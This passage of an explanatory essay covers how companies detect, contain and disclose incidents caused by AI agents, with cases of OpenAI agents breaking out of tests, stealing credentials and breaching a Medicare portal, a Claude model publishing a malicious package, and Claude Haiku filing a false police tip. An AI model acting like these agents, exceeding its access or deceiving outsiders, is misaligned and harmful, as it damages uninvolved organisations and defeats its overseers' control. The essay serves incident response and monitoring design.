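*pr* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

If 7% of alarms are real and a pause costs $2 a minute, the shop should pause the agent when a real incident would cost more than about $27 a minute. Pausing 1,000 agents would cost $2,000 a minute, so the damage would have to exceed about $26,600 a minute. If staff find evidence that raises the probability of a real incident to 50%, these thresholds fall to $2 and $2,000 a minute. The length of the check doesn't affect the decision, because both costs grow in proportion to it.

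Damage rarely accumulates at a steady rate. The copying in the database theft that Sysdig observed took under two minutes, and few people answer a page that quickly on a Sunday night, so only an automatic response could have stopped it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that flags unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment or probe it aggressively. A flag blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This response suits behaviour that legitimate work seldom requires, but using it for every unusual file read would interrupt too much legitimate work.

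Automatic repairs are riskier than automatic stops. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make a wrong decision and then worsen the situation with further actions based on it. For example, an agent that repeatedly restarts a failing service may turn a slow website into an outage. A program that suspends an agent should therefore do so once, then leave the repair to a person.

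### From confirmation to restoration

To confirm an alarm, staff have to establish what the agent did and whether anyone authorised it. At the shop, they would read Friday's request, check who owns the address and find out what the agent sent. The harm continues if they accept a wrong explanation or insist on certainty before acting, so the agent should stay suspended until the developer wakes up.

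Containment has to cover everything the agent can still act through, including its credentials, helper agents and scheduled jobs. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI shut down six groups of containers that its agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts. If staff had stopped only the runs, later agents could have used those accounts.

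Stopping a whole class of runs took much longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the persistent research model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and stopped another version with little traffic. A company needs to be able to list everything running on a model to stop it all quickly.

Staff should preserve evidence when containing an agent, because deleting its container stops it but may destroy the only copy of its files. They can cut the machine's network access, copy its memory and disk, and then shut it down. Leaving an agent running to gather more evidence is seldom worth the risk. If OpenAI had immediately deleted the contents of the agents' outside storage account, it would have removed the agents' tools but also the credentials that linked its investigation to Hugging Face's.

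An agent may affect people it never targeted. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a Claude model that published a malicious software package during a hacking test, believing the public registry was part of a simulation. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages and was not an intended target. The model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's systems.

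Searching for affected parties also involves a choice between speed and completeness. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company used an AI agent for this search partly because it wanted to disclose quickly, and that the search missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in the missed set. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further cases as severe. Waiting for the larger search would have delayed the notices to three organisations, so disclosing early and correcting the record later was the better choice.

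A notice should state what the agent reached, what the recipient should do now and what remains uncertain. Hugging Face published its disclosure while still assessing whether customer data had been affected, and advised all users to replace their access tokens. Some users probably replaced tokens that nobody had stolen, but replacing a token takes a few minutes, while a stolen one can keep working until its owner replaces it. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

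Restoring service too early can restart the incident, as OpenAI found after it resumed its tests on 7 July. After 20 July, it was more cautious and approved each workload separately, with restricted network access and added monitoring. It did not automatically approve even lower-risk cyber tests. It also rebuilt the compromised cluster, its database and its storage.

A rebuild should include new keys and a search for anything the agents left behind. Earlier agents had left behind the signing key that other agents recovered on 19 July, along with code for forging tokens. This happened before OpenAI had discovered the key's theft, but the same thing could happen after a failed clean-up.

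### The new rules at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In its August report, OpenAI describes new response rules for its chain-of-thought monitors. It lists them all under "Changes made", although several were unfinished.

| Rule | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Notify security and research staff, with a goal of 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces | In place |
| Page staff at any hour for the most severe alerts | In place |
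| Let paged staff end the experiment | In place |
| Expect staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish a false positive within 30 minutes | In place |
| End an evaluation automatically if paged staff do not respond | In development |
| Find and halt all evaluations of one kind across the company | In development |
| Define which behaviour requires escalation, and how severe it is | In development |
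| Specify which teams respond and who may stop, isolate or restore systems | Planned |

If staff use both half-hours in full, an agent can keep running for an hour after the monitor flags it. That is still much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July, when it took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, although the alert that day came from a security tool and the rule would have had to cover those alerts too. But an hour is too long for some attacks. The agents shared Hugging Face's production credentials 26 minutes after the first leak.

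The most important change is that staff who are unsure must now pause the activity, whereas the on-call staff on 27 June could advise that stopping was unnecessary. The new rule still depends on what counts as a false positive, because someone might dismiss an alert about scanning as normal for a hacking test. Defining which behaviour requires escalation would make that mistake less likely, but OpenAI was still writing those definitions in August. Until automatic termination works, the pause also depends on someone answering the page, so the agent will keep running if nobody answers on a Sunday.

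On 16 September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was introducing a new process for staff to raise safety issues internally. This could help prevent a repeat of May, when one team's observations did not reach the leaders responsible for responding. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported two further incidents that OpenAI rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months afterwards. A 30-minute limit has no effect on an incident until a person or system flags it.

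Under Hugging Face's new rule, a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which addresses the weekend delay. But if the system never rated the July attack as critical, as reported in several accounts, a faster page would not have helped, and the severity ratings also had to change. In its disclosure, Hugging Face does not explain how it rates severity now or what a responder must do after the page.

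### Attack logs that commercial models would not analyse

After the intrusion, Hugging Face wanted language models to reconstruct the timeline from the agents' recorded actions, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. It first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained many real attack commands and exploit payloads.

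Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines, which kept the attack data and the credentials in it inside the company. Hugging Face reports that AI analysis took hours, while such work would usually take days.

Hugging Face complained that the safeguards cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. It wrote that the attacker was bound by no usage policy, while the safeguards held up the victim's investigation. Hugging Face did not yet know that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, running with the usual cyber safeguards switched off for a test. The incident therefore shows that safeguards can obstruct a victim, but it is poor evidence about whether they obstruct outside attackers.

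Providers have a good reason to block such requests. OpenAI says it uses these systems to keep potentially dangerous cybersecurity tasks from reaching its models. An attacker whose exploit has failed could submit the same log as a defender and ask what went wrong. Claiming that the work is defensive proves little, since the spying group Anthropic calls GTG-1002 told Claude the same thing. Wrongly refusing a defender may delay an investigation by hours, but wrongly helping an attacker may lead to another company losing its data. Hugging Face itself writes that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

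A provider could reduce the conflict by approving a company's security team before an incident, although an intruder who took over the team's account would gain the same access. Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines. The company could test one on old logs with dummy passwords. It should not give that model any tools that can change live systems, because the attacker may have left prompt injections in the logs.

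### Late detection and late notification

The delay before a victim hears about an incident is the time taken to detect it plus the time from detection to notifying the victim. Both were long in OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian Eastern time (18 June UTC), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. The team emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

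OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patients' records, so the direct harm was limited. But for at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about a flaw that let outsiders run commands on a government server without a password, and the server's owner apparently didn't. Anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it.

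The notice then went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia noticed it until a sweep of the inbox almost 36 hours later. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's criticism of OpenAI. That criticism is justified, although the government's own handling added to the delay.

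On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a form to Philadelphia police falsely claiming to have seen someone who matched the suspect's description, though the page gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

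Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and published its report two days later. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

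The table adds the July intrusion and the three incidents from Anthropic's hacking tests. In the Hugging Face row, detection means the day OpenAI linked its agents to the breach.

| Incident | Date | Company detected it | First notice to those affected | Days to detect | Days to notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | At most 54 | At least 29 |
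| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 | 9 |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 85 to 114 for the earliest | 3 |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 | 0 |

Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Detection took up almost 90% of that delay, so better monitoring would have helped far more than faster reporting. In the Medicare breach, prompt reporting alone would have saved at least four weeks.

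Anthropic's July incidents show that a company can detect intrusions very late and still notify the affected organisations quickly. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and identified the incidents the next day. The two organisations it first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This broad stop makes some tests less realistic, but it is reasonable when the company has just learned that a false police report went undetected for ten weeks.

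Companies should record when an incident began, when the first alert or report arrived, when staff confirmed it and when the affected party acknowledged the notice. Without the time of the first alert, a company could make its notification look prompt by counting only from the end of its investigation. The acknowledgement matters because an email can go unread, as OpenAI's did. If the shop's agent breaks into a delivery company's system, the shop should both phone and email that company's security staff, and keep trying until someone confirms receipt.
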